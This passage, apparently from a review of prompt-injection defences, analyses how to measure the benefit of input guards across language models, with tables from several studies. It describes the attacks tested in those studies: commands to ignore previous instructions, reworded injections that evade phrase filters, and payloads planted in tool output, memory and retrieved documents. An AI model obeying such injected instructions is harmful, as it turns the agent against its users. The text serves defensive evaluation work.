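attacks. The table applies this to a guard that halves attack success. Its last column assumes a paired test in which no attack changes in the wrong direction.

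| Effect of the guard | Attacks per condition, unpaired | Attacks, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 80% → 40% | 20 | 19 |
| 10% → 5% | 430 | 157 |
| 1% → 0.5% | 4,700 | 1,580 |

A test set that is large enough to measure a guard's benefit on a weak model can therefore be almost useless for a strong one, even if the guard catches the same share of successful attacks on both.

In the extreme case, the baseline is zero because every attack fails even without the guard. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had seen no cases of a given complication in a series of more than 30 patients.

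*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) shows how common such zeros can be. It tested ten small models on 94 prompts, including some role-playing jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded between 31% and 71% of the time on four models and never on the other six. For those six, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 3.2%. At that rate, a system that receives 10,000 such prompts a day could still face about 300 successful attacks. The guard's value on those models is unknown because no guard could improve on zero out of 94, which is a floor effect. Putting the limit below 0.5% would take 600 attacks without a success.

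An attack success rate of zero may also mean that the attack never reached the model, and faulty tests can overstate the rate too. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) traced a reported rate of 62.8% on Llama-3.1-8B largely to undelivered attack texts and faulty scoring. After the corrections the rate was 0%, although the model reached the injected content in 41 of 43 attacks. With only those 41 attacks to go on, the upper limit on the true rate is about 7%. A guard tested with the faulty setup could have appeared to prevent dozens of hijackings that never happened.

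### Variation between runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next even without a guard. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. When a guard is added, some attacks will therefore switch from success to failure, or from failure to success, by chance. This reduces the advantage of pairing. Running each attack several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such resampling.

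A useful check is to run the unguarded condition twice and count how many outcomes change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind that compares two samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero.

Repeated runs don't replace new attacks, because runs of the same injection tend to succeed or fail together, even when it is pasted into different documents. Standard errors that account for this clustering can be more than three times as large as those that treat every run as independent, according to *evalci*. If they are three times as large, 900 runs provide only as much information as 100 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument* handles a similar problem by resampling whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases, and a study of guards could resample whole attacks.

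Small samples can make the measured benefit of a guard too imprecise to be useful. Aljumaily and colleagues tested a prompt warning with 24 runs per condition, and their intervals were about 20 points either way. They hadn't kept the raw log and had to reconstruct the counts from printed rates, so nobody can redo the tests on the original samples.

### Attack sets and averages

The researchers' choice of attacks largely determines the baseline. On the Qasper dataset in *PIArena* (2026), a platform for evaluating injections and defences, the attack success rate without a defence ranged from 10% to 99%.

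| Attack in PIArena | Without a guard | With Prompt Guard | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Combined | 28% | 25% | 3 points |
| Strategy | 99% | 79% | 20 points |

A study using only the direct attack would find that the model is fairly robust and the guard is useless, while a study using only the strategy attack would find that the model has almost no resistance and the guard provides a 20-point benefit.

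A guard that catches the same share of attacks whatever the model brings a larger absolute benefit to weak models, and averaging over models can hide this. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* gives a medical parallel in which a hypothetical treatment cuts every patient's risk by 25%. Across all patients, doctors must treat 50 people to prevent one event, but the number is 20 for high-risk patients and 100 for typical ones.

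An average can also hide that a defence helps most on the model that was already the most resistant. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested spotlighting, an in-prompt defence rather than an input guard. Across four of its models, average attack success fell from 18.1% to 16.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounted for half of that drop. It had the lowest baseline of the four, and its rate fell from 11.1% to 8.1%. The rate for DeepSeek V3.1, which had the highest baseline, fell only from 23.2% to 22.1%.

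### Plotting benefit against baseline

With results for several models, it is tempting to plot each model's absolute reduction against its baseline and look for an upward slope. But the baseline is on both axes, because the reduction is the baseline minus the guarded rate. Let *a*<sub>g</sub> be the guarded rate. If *a* and *a*<sub>g</sub> are unrelated across models and have the same standard deviation *σ*, then

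$$\operatorname{corr}(a,\;a-a_g)=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma\cdot\sqrt2\,\sigma}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx 0.71 .$$

A useless guard can produce this correlation through regression to the mean. Suppose ten models all obey exactly 20% of injections, and researchers run 50 attacks on each without the guard and 50 with it. By chance, the measured baselines will range from roughly 10% to 30%. A model that obeyed 28% without the guard will probably obey closer to 20% with it, so the guard will appear to lower its rate by about 8 points, while a model that started at 12% will appear to get about 8 points worse.

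Medical researchers made this mistake when they asked whether sicker patients gain more from a treatment. Sharp, Thompson and Altman warned in the *BMJ* in 1996 that such analyses could lead to seriously flawed conclusions. A popular alternative, described in *Effect Model Law*, is the L'Abbé plot, which puts the risk without treatment on the horizontal axis and the risk with treatment on the vertical. Points on the diagonal show no effect. If a guard had a constant catch rate *c*, every model would fall on a straight line through the origin with slope 1 − *c*. This plot is easier to interpret than a plot of reductions, but Sharp and colleagues found that it is also biased in most circumstances.

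The remaining bias comes from error in the measured baseline. Guolo (2021), in *Measurement errors in control risk regression*, starts from a linear model,

$$\eta_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\xi_i+\varepsilon_i ,$$

where *ξ* and *η* are the true risks without and with treatment in study *i*, usually as log-odds or logarithms of the rates, and *ε* is the variation that baseline risk doesn't explain. For guards, with each model in the place of a study and logarithms of the rates, *β*₁ = 1 means that the catch rate is the same whatever the baseline. A value below 1 means that the guard catches a smaller share of the successful attacks on stronger models. Measurement error typically pulls the estimate of *β*₁ towards zero, so an ordinary regression could suggest that guards work less well on strong models even if the catch rate is constant.

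Several methods correct for this. One that performed satisfactorily in all of Guolo's simulations adds extra noise to the data, measures how the estimate changes as the noise grows, and extrapolates back to no noise. Tran and Guolo (2025), in *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study‐Level Covariates in Meta‐Analysis*, describe a model that treats the number of events in each group as a binomial count and the true baseline as unknown. This would suit tests of strong language models, where the number of successful attacks can be zero and so have no logarithm. The model also accounts for other characteristics of each study, but fitting such a model can fail when there are few studies, and tests of guards rarely cover many language models. A version for guards would also have to account for the same attacks being used with and without the guard.

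Simpler precautions remove much of the problem. Researchers can estimate each model's baseline from one half of the attacks and the guard's benefit from the other half, so that chance error in the baseline doesn't carry over into the benefit. With replayed verdicts, they can estimate *c* directly as the share of otherwise successful attacks that the guard blocks, and a useless guard then scores zero on every model. The error matters most when true baselines are close together, such as between 0% and 3%. It matters far less when comparing baselines of 2% and 80%, where a larger absolute reduction on the weaker model is almost arithmetically certain and the catch rate is more interesting.

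Even a correct regression compares models that differ in many ways besides susceptibility, such as size and training data. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, stresses that such comparisons are observational. Sharp and colleagues preferred to relate the treatment effect to measured patient characteristics. For models, one such characteristic could be whether the developer used adversarial training. A cleaner experiment would put the same guard in front of one model before and after that training. Cochrane also warns against comparing statistical significance between subgroups. A guard may have a significant benefit on a weak model and a non-significant one on a strong model even if its catch rate is the same on both, so researchers should test the difference between the two effects directly.

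### What a study should report

A claim about a guard's added benefit needs:

- the exact base model, tasks and harness, and the guard's threshold;
- the source of the attacks, how the researchers selected them, and whether attackers could adapt to the guard;
- attack success for each model with the guard off and on, judged by the attacker's effect;
- the number of attacks that changed in each direction, or the number of successful attacks that the guard blocked;
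- intervals that allow for repeated runs of the same attack, with an upper limit wherever there were no successes;
- the false positive rate at the same threshold, and a log of individual runs.

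## Controlled experiments with one guard in front of several models

Researchers can test whether a guard helps weak models more than strong ones by putting it in front of several models and sending them all the same attacks, but few have done so. The best example is from Hossain and colleagues, who ran their phrase-matching system, ChannelGuard, in front of five models. Aljumaily and colleagues tested a detector with two models. Two chatbot studies report a filter's average effect, one across three models and the other across seven.

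### A phrase-matching guard in front of five models

In the tests of ChannelGuard, several copies of one base model answered trivia questions as a team. A planner split the question into subtasks, three workers answered them using a simulated tool and a shared memory, and a synthesizer wrote the final reply. Hossain and colleagues tried five base models: GPT-5 on Microsoft Azure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each condition used the same 30 questions. An attack counted as successful if the harmless string ATTACK_SUCCESS appeared in the final reply.

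Each direct injection put one of five blunt commands in front of the question, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions and output that string. The guard ran at its default blocking threshold of 0.60.

With the guard, the number of successful attacks out of the 30 direct injections fell from 24 to 1 on Qwen3-4B and from 23 to 3 on Llama-3.1-8B. On these two models, every attack whose outcome changed went from succeeding to failing, and McNemar's test gives p-values far below 0.001. On GPT-5, successes fell from 10 to 5. Six attacks stopped working and one started working, which gives p = 0.125, so the drop could be due to chance.

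GPT-5 was already behind Azure's own content filter, which stopped 6 of the 30 injections in the run without ChannelGuard, so the GPT-5 result measures what ChannelGuard adds to an existing filter. GPT-5 is also the only strong model in this part of the study, because Hossain and colleagues didn't send direct injections to the two Claude models.

Their test of different thresholds gives a more consistent comparison. The guard blocked nothing at 0.835 and became stricter as they lowered the threshold.

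| Threshold | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.835 | 77% | 70% | 17% |
| 0.775 | 60% | 57% | 13% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 33% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 3% | 10% | 7% |

Compared with a guard that blocks nothing, the default setting prevented 73 successes per 100 attacks on Qwen, 60 on Llama and 10 on GPT-5. The relative reductions were 96%, 86% and 60%, though the GPT-5 figure is based on a drop from five successes to two. Setting the threshold at 0.70 instead of 0.60 would have made attacks on Qwen nine times as likely to succeed and hardly affected GPT-5.

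On GPT-5, the guard prevented between zero and eight successes in 30 direct injections, depending on which of the study's runs are compared. In the main comparison, 10 of 30 injections succeeded without ChannelGuard and 5 succeeded with the full guard at its default settings. With the same settings, 2 of 30 succeeded in a test that removed the guard's gates one at a time, and 3 of 30 in a test of longer and shorter phrase lists. With the gate on the user's message switched off, 4 of 30 succeeded on GPT-5, whereas on Qwen and Llama the number of successes returned to within two of the unguarded level.

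Hossain and colleagues estimate that results drift by about one attack per 30 between runs, which looks too low for GPT-5. The number of injections blocked on GPT-5 also differed, with 21 in the main comparison and 17 in the other two tests. The input gate made all of these blocks and always classifies the same text the same way, so the injections must have differed between runs, perhaps because the software drew different commands from the set of five. If they also differed between the guarded and unguarded runs, the McNemar test on GPT-5 paired the questions but not the attacks.

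The phrase list also gave the guard an advantage that it wouldn't have in practice. Three of the 20 phrases contain ATTACK_SUCCESS, the string the attacks were designed to produce, and one of these three was the closest match in about half of all blocks on Qwen and Llama. To test how much this helped, Hossain and colleagues replaced the string with random text in 90 tool and memory attacks. The gates still blocked all 90 on Qwen and 88 on Llama, so they were mostly matching the wording around the string. But the researchers didn't run this test on direct injections, which account for the guard's large reductions.

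### Reworded attacks and other guards on the same models

Hossain and colleagues also wrote injections that avoid the listed phrases. One asks the model, as part of a quality check, to reply only with the words "ATTACK" and "SUCCESS" joined by an underscore. Against these injections, ChannelGuard barely reduced the attack success rate on Qwen and left it unchanged at 67% on GPT-5 and 57% on Llama.

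Reworded attacks made GPT-5 the most susceptible of the three models, although it had resisted the blunt attacks best. Its 67% attack success rate may overstate the danger, because the request arrives in the user's own message and asks for two harmless words, so a model that follows instructions well has little reason to refuse. Still, how resistant a model appears can depend on the attack set, even within a single experiment.

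The study compared ChannelGuard with other defences on the same models. One was a classifier that prompts Claude to judge the user's message.

| Attack and defence | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no added guard | 80% | 77% | 33% |
| Direct, ChannelGuard | 3% | 10% | 17% |
| Direct, Claude classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded, no added guard | 63% | 57% | 67% |
| Reworded, ChannelGuard | 60% | 57% | 67% |
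| Reworded, Claude classifier | 0% | 0% | 43% |

The classifier prevented every successful injection on the two open models and every successful direct injection on GPT-5. Its benefit against direct injections therefore equals each model's baseline attack success rate.

The 43% on GPT-5 is puzzling because the classifier reads only the message. If it let 13 reworded attacks through to GPT-5, it should have let the same 13 through to Qwen. Qwen resisted only 11 of the 30 without the classifier, so at least two of the 13 should have succeeded, but none did. The cloud and local tests probably differed in the wording of the attacks or in the classifier's verdicts, so comparisons between GPT-5 and the open models are less controlled than the shared design suggests.

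Another defence, SmoothLLM, makes several slightly scrambled copies of the input and combines the model's answers to them. It reduced the success rate of reworded attacks to between 13% and 20% on all three models. The base model answers every copy, so SmoothLLM's effect depends on how that model handles scrambled text, and it isn't a guard in the sense of a separate component.

### Borrowed safety

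Hossain and colleagues also recorded what stopped each attack. They call protection "borrowed" if it comes from the base model or the cloud provider, and "owned" if it comes from a component the application's developer controls. Their clearest evidence comes from 90 injections placed in tool outputs and stored memory.

| Base model | Stopped by Azure's filter, no gates | Stopped by the model or verifier, no gates | Succeeded, no gates | Blocked by ChannelGuard once installed |
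|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 36 | 0 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

No attack succeeded on any model once ChannelGuard was in place. On Llama, none had succeeded without it either, so the guard had no measured benefit there, even though its gates blocked all 90 attacks. An operator who looked only at the log of blocked attacks would wrongly conclude that the guard had prevented 90 hijackings.

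The guard's measured benefit on Llama was zero because none of the 90 attacks succeeded even without it (a floor effect). Llama's true attack success rate could still be as high as about 3%, so the guard may prevent a few successes that this test was too small to detect. On Qwen, the guard eliminated all six successful attacks.

The "model or verifier" category is broad. With or without ChannelGuard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the workers' answers for safety, and the system could discard the ones it flagged. Of the 84 attacks on Qwen that failed without the gates, 59 ended with this verifier flagging an answer and the system refusing to reply. On Llama, 22 of 90 did. The workers' prompt also told them not to follow instructions found in tool outputs or memory. The baselines therefore measure a partly defended system, and Qwen3-4B without these defenses might have obeyed many more of the injections.

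The distinction between borrowed and owned protection matters when a developer changes the model. If a team moves from GPT-5 on Azure to Qwen3-4B on its own computers without ChannelGuard, the success rate of direct injections rises from 33% to 80%, and that of tool and memory attacks rises from 0% to 7%. With ChannelGuard, the success rate of direct injections falls from 17% to 3%, and that of tool and memory attacks stays at zero. A guard that prevents nothing with the current model can therefore be worth keeping in case the model changes, provided that it catches attacks that would succeed against the new one. ChannelGuard does not provide this benefit for reworded attacks.

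Even owned protection depends partly on the model. The gates always return the same verdict on the same text, but the model has already processed some of the text they read. One attack plants a memory entry that starts innocently and turns into an injection by its fifth or sixth sentence. The memory gate blocked this attack in all 30 runs on both Qwen and Llama, but in none on GPT-5. Hossain and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's earlier steps changed the text before it reached the gate. Another attack uses forged records of the user's consent to justify the injected instruction. The gate blocked 20 of these attempts on GPT-5, 11 on Qwen and none on Llama, but all of them failed with or without the gate.

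### A detector made from the base model

Aljumaily and colleagues mainly studied rule-based monitors that check an agent's actions, but their experiments also include an injection detector. They first ran a simulation, based on the log-odds model, in which they could set the language model's susceptibility directly. As they raised susceptibility from very low to very high, the attack success rate rose from 2.2% to 98.2% with a warning in the prompt, but only from 0.5% to 37.9% with spotlighting and a detector.

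The difference follows from the simulation's assumption that the detector's catch rate doesn't depend on the model, so the sweep illustrates the theory but doesn't test it. Elsewhere in the study, Aljumaily and colleagues assume that a detector catches 60% of attacks. At that rate, about 40% of attacks would succeed on a fully obedient model, which is close to the simulated figure.

Because the assumed law had failed on Qwen2.5-1.5B, as described earlier, Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the simulation with the obedience rates they had measured on that model, keeping the assumed detector. The most effective attack wording claimed that the document's owner required the action. With that wording, adding the detector to spotlighting lowered the attacker's success rate from 46% to 19% on one attempt, but only from 99.5% to 86.5% over ten attempts. This pattern matches the repeated-attempts arithmetic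 for a guard that misses 40% of attacks on a model this obedient.

In the final experiment, real models carried out 13 office and industrial tasks with simulated tools, such as sending emails and changing equipment settings. The injections were in the tools' output. Each defence faced 156 attacks per model, and each model also attempted 78 tasks without an attack. The table shows how often the model proposed the attacker's action and how often it completed the tasks without an attack.

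| Defence | 1.5B: attacks obeyed | 1.5B: harmless tasks completed | 7B: attacks obeyed | 7B: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| Warning | 65% | 59% | 55% | 100% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 47% | 54% | 42% | 100% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 12% | 37% | 0% | 100% |

The warning and the spotlighting act on the base model, so only the last step resembles adding an input guard. That step lowered obedience to injected instructions by 35 percentage points on the smaller model and 42 on the larger one, relative reductions of 74% and 100%. None of the 156 attacks on the larger model succeeded, which puts the upper end of the 95% interval for its success rate at about 2%.

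This comparison is weak evidence about how a guard's benefit depends on baseline susceptibility, because spotlighting had already brought the two models to similar levels, 47% and 42%. The guards also differed, since each detector was the base model itself with a different prompt. Qwen2.5-7B followed 86% of injections as an agent, but none succeeded when it also served as the detector, much as Shi and colleagues found with GPT-4.1. To separate the quality of the guard from the weakness of the model, researchers would need to put each model's detector in front of the other model. They would also need to test the detector without spotlighting, which Aljumaily and colleagues didn't do.

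The weaker detector probably also did more damage to ordinary work. Qwen2.5-1.5B's completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 54% (95% interval 43–64%) to 37% (27–48%) when the detector was added, while the larger model's rate did not fall. The two intervals overlap, so the size of the loss is uncertain. If the pattern holds, a developer who uses a small model as its own detector gets less protection and loses more harmless tasks than one who does the same with a larger model.

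The detector protected better against repeated attacks than the simulation had predicted. Aljumaily and colleagues used the success rates on each task to calculate an attacker's chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Adding the detector lowered that chance from 84% to 38% on the smaller model and from 60% to 0% on the larger. An average catch rate of 74% would not give 38% if every attempt had the same chance of success. The remaining successes must have been concentrated in a few tasks, so repeating the attack on other tasks gains the attacker little. However, all the attacks were static, and nobody tried to write injections to fool the detector.

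Scoring errors are unlikely to explain such large effects. Two of the researchers labelled 200 attack runs by hand and agreed with the automatic scoring on at least 96% of each sample. However, the smaller model produced empty or unreadable output in 13% of attack runs, which may hide some successful attacks.

### Input screening for chatbots that retrieve documents

Many chatbots add retrieved documents to the prompt before answering, which exposes them to both direct and indirect injection. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tested a three-layer defence on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

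- Input screening checks the user's message against known attack patterns and a trained classifier.
- Context assembly labels each piece of text by source, tells the model which sources it may obey, and scans retrieved documents for attack phrases.
- Output auditing checks the model's answer before the user sees it.

All three layers together lowered attack success from 71.4% to 11.3%, a reduction of 60.1 percentage points (84% in relative terms). Input screening alone lowered it to 44.2%, a reduction of 27.2 points (38%), so less than half of the combined reduction is evidence for the effect of an input guard.

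Part of the reason is that the screening isn't applied to retrieved documents, which carried 100 of the 284 test attacks. If attacks in users' messages and in documents succeeded equally often on the undefended models, the screening prevented about 59% of the message attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and none of the document attacks. A guard's catch rate over a mixed set depends heavily on how many of the attacks it screens.

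Ahmed and colleagues tested every combination of the three layers, so their results also show what input screening adds to systems that already resist some attacks.

| Defences already in place | Without input screening | With input screening | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 44.2% | 27.2 points | 38% |
| Context assembly | 51.8% | 31.5% | 20.3 points | 39% |
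| Output auditing | 38.6% | 26.7% | 11.9 points | 31% |
| Both | 22.4% | 11.3% | 11.1 points | 50% |

As the rest of the system gets harder to attack, the screening prevents fewer successful attacks, but the relative reduction stays between 31% and 50%, close to what a constant catch rate would produce. However, the stronger systems here are the same three models with extra defences, and a model that resists injections through its own training might fail on different attacks. The screening also passes a warning to the output check when it flags a message as suspicious but doesn't block it, which may account for some of the gain in the last two rows.

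According to the study's abstract, the combined effect of the layers exceeds the sum of their individual contributions. This is wrong in percentage points, because the separate reductions add up to 79.6 points, more than the full system's 60.1 and more than the baseline itself. A fairer comparison assumes that each layer removes the same share of successful attacks whatever the others do. The remaining rate would then be 17.3%. The actual rate is 11.3%, so the layers did complement each other.

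These numbers may be unreliable. The false positive rate fell from 5.1% with input screening alone to 4.8% with all three layers, even though a harmless message blocked by the screening should stay blocked whatever the later layers do. Many of the attacks were paraphrases of one another, and the paper doesn't say whether paraphrases of one attack could appear in both the training and test sets. If they did, the classifier would look better than it is on new attacks.

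Ahmed and colleagues tabulate only averages over the three models and show the results for each model in a chart. They describe GPT-4o's undefended rate as only modestly lower than those of the two smaller models, and conclude that upgrading the model can't replace structural defences. Their data can't support such a general conclusion, because none of the three models resists injections well. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks on models producing compliance documents, and measured a rate of 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on the much newer Claude Sonnet 5. In that test, the upgrade would have cut attack success by 81%, about the same relative reduction as Ahmed and colleagues got from all three layers.

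In an earlier study, *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) directly address the relationship with baseline susceptibility. They placed malicious text in retrieved documents and tested seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Mistral 7B. Their content filter compares texts by meaning, as ChannelGuard does, and gives a passage a high score if it is far from harmless documents and close to known attacks. The filter alone lowered the average attack success rate from 73.2% to 41.0%, a reduction of 32.2 points, or 44%. Adding a structured prompt and an output check lowered it to 8.7%.

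They report that the defences produced larger absolute reductions on more vulnerable models, while the relative reduction was similar across models. A constant catch rate would produce this pattern, but they observed it for the whole framework and over a narrow range of baseline attack success rates, from 61.4% on Claude 2.1 to 82.3% on Mistral 7B. The similar relative reduction is therefore weak evidence of what would happen on a model that resists 95% of attacks.

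The filter cut the success of basic attacks by 78% and of the most sophisticated attacks by 42%, a larger difference than the claim of similar reductions might suggest. Strong models already tend to resist basic attacks, so the 42% figure is probably the better guide to how much such a filter would help them.

### Reductions across the studies

The table below covers only steps that add an input guard. The baseline for Aljumaily and colleagues' detector already includes spotlighting. Azure's filter was active in the GPT-5 tests both with and without the added guard.

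| Guard and attack | Base model | Baseline | With the guard | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChannelGuard, direct | Qwen3-4B | 80.0% | 3.3% | 76.7 points | 96% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 10.0% | 66.7 points | 87% |
| | GPT-5 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 16.7 points | 50% |
| ChannelGuard, reworded | GPT-5 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 points | 0% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 63.3% | 60.0% | 3.3 points | 5% |
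| | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7% | 56.7% | 0 points | 0% |
| ChannelGuard, tool and memory | Qwen3-4B | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7 points | 100% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 points | undefined |
| Claude classifier, direct | Qwen3-4B | 80.0% | 0% | 80.0 points | 100% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 0% | 76.7 points | 100% |
| | GPT-5 | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3 points | 100% |
| Claude classifier, reworded | GPT-5 | 66.7% | 43.3% | 23.3 points | 35% |
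| | Qwen3-4B | 63.3% | 0% | 63.3 points | 100% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7% | 0% | 56.7 points | 100% |
| Detector added to spotlighting | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 12% | 35 points | 74% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 0% | 42 points | 100% |
| Input screening, retrieval chatbot | Average of three | 71.4% | 44.2% | 27.2 points | 38% |
| Content filter, retrieval chatbot | Average of seven | 73.2% | 41.0% | 32.2 points | 44% |

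The relative reduction in successful attacks ranges from 0% to 100%, and it depends more on the guard and the type of attack than on the model. On one model, Qwen3-4B, ChannelGuard cut successful direct injections by 96% and successful reworded injections by 5%.

With the same guard and attack, results for the two open models are always similar, but those for GPT-5 differ. ChannelGuard stopped 23 of the 24 direct injections that worked on Qwen but only 6 of the 10 that worked on GPT-5, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.02 in an exact test). One would expect a lower catch rate on the stronger model if Azure and GPT-5 had already stopped the obvious attacks. But the injections probably weren't identical across the two sets of runs, and ten working attacks are too few for a firm conclusion.

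The table includes few strong models. Of these, only GPT-5 had any successful attacks for a guard to prevent, and it had Azure's filter in front of it. Both Claude models have a baseline of zero. No base model in the table is newer than 2025, and the only non-zero baseline below 33% belongs to Qwen3-4B, a small model with a strong verifier behind it.

Other experiments also don't show how a guard's benefit depends on the model behind it. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* tested an input filter and four other lightweight defences on open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. It used more advanced prompts on the models with defences than on those without, so comparing the results would not isolate the filter's effect. The defences stopped simple attacks, but long prompts built around chains of reasoning consistently got past them.

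The most useful missing experiment would put a guard in front of a model like Claude Sonnet 5, whose baseline attack success rate in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* was low but well above zero, averaging 10.7%. Three small open models in the same test obeyed 84–90% of the injections. Sonnet 5 obeyed none that tried to override its instructions and at most 5% of those meant to break the output format, leak data or suppress content, so its average must come mainly from other kinds of attack. ChannelGuard's phrase list consists largely of override commands, so it would mostly block attacks that already fail on this model.

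## Agent benchmarks that compare available guards

An agent benchmark gives a model a task to do with tools, such as paying a bill or repairing a program, and hides an injection in a file, web page or tool output that the model will read. It scores whether the attacker's action took place and whether the agent completed the user's task. Both scores matter for guards, because a guard could stop every injection by blocking everything the agent reads, but the agent then couldn't do its task.

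A guard can add little on such a benchmark for two reasons. It may detect few of the injections, for instance because they look unlike the attacks it was trained on. Or the model's baseline may be low, meaning that few attacks would have succeeded even without the guard. Low detection is a weakness of the guard, and it is visible on any model that obeys the attacks. When the baseline is low, even a good guard can add little, so the result is a poor measure of the guard's quality.

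### Prompt Guard 2 in front of twelve models

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests the same guards in front of 12 base models. The benchmark has 60 user tasks covering shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday chores such as paying bills. Pairing these tasks with injected instructions gives 560 attacks. All of them use one template, which presents the injected instruction as an important message that takes priority over the user's request.

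AgentDyn follows the design of AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, but its tasks are longer, averaging 7.1 steps compared with 3.5. Every task also contains at least one harmless instruction that the agent has to follow, such as a message telling it to fetch a one-time password from the user's inbox.

As in LlamaFirewall, the system discards any tool output that Prompt Guard 2 flags. The table shows the classifier's effect without the rest of LlamaFirewall.

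| Base model | ASR, no guard | ASR, Prompt Guard 2 | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Tasks completed under attack, without → with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | 28.5% | 21.5 points | 43% | 36% → 14% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 27.2% | 10.7 points | 28% | 56% → 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.6% | 23.9% | 13.7 points | 37% | 24% → 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.7% | 22.0% | 0.7 points | 3% | 11% → 11% |
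| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 14.5% | 6.1 points | 30% | 57% → 17% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 14.6% | 12.2% | 2.4 points | 17% | 16% → 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 11.1% | 0.8 points | 7% | 6% → 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11.9% | 8.2% | 3.7 points | 31% | 55% → 28% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.7% | 5.2% | 6.4 points | 55% | 54% → 30% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.0% | 3.7% | 1.3 points | 25% | 50% → 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.2 points | 23% | 71% → 41% |
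| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4 points | 100% | 65% → 34% |

The three most susceptible models gain 11 to 21 points from the guard, and the three most resistant gain at most 1.3. The relative reductions on the most resistant models mean little because so few attacks succeeded without the guard. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, successful attacks fell from five to four out of 560, and on GPT-5-mini from two to none.

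A model's baseline vulnerability doesn't fully explain how much the guard helps. Without the guard, Qwen3-235B followed more of the injections than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, yet the guard helped it far less. The guard's performance also varied greatly by task type within the benchmark.

| Tasks | Average ASR of the 12 models, no guard | With Prompt Guard 2 | Relative reduction | Claude Sonnet 4.5: tasks completed under attack, without → with the guard |
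|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 9.4% | 2.9% | 69% | 54% → 39% |
| GitHub | 14.3% | 6.1% | 57% | 73% → 7% |
| Everyday chores | 32.6% | 30.3% | 7% | 85% → 78% |

In the everyday tasks, the guard helped little because it detected few injections. GPT-4o mini obeyed 80% of the injections in these tasks without the guard and 79.5% with it.

The guard had the opposite problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the GitHub tasks, where it could hardly improve security because only two of 180 attacks succeeded without it. But it must have flagged many of the injected outputs, because the agent lost data it needed and completed only 7% of the user's tasks, compared with 73% without the guard. False alarms don't explain the drop, since the model completed 70% of the GitHub tasks with the guard when there was no attack. The guard was detecting attacks that would almost always have failed anyway, and each detection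 could stop the agent from finishing the user's task.

It is unclear why the guard detected attacks so poorly in the everyday tasks. The attack template was the same in all tasks, so the difference must lie in the injected requests or the surrounding text. With the guard, successful GitHub attacks fell from 74 to zero on GPT-4o mini but only from 24 to 23 on Qwen3-Coder. Since the guard's verdict depends only on the text, the two models probably followed different injections, or read them alongside different material. Some of the smaller changes are surely noise. On Qwen3-235B, successful shopping attacks rose from 9 to 16 out of 180 with the guard, which could be due to chance.

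Spotlighting, an in-prompt defence that Li and colleagues tested on the same attacks, had even less consistent effects. It cut attack success on Gemini 2.5 Flash by 20 points but raised it on Qwen3-235B by 5 points.

### Guards that stop the agent as well as the attack

Two other classifiers appear far more secure on AgentDyn. With Protect AI's detector, attack success was at most 1.4% on every model. With PIGuard, a detector built partly by the same researchers, it was at most 2.0%. On GPT-4o mini, each reduced attack success by almost 49 percentage points, more than twice as much as Prompt Guard 2.

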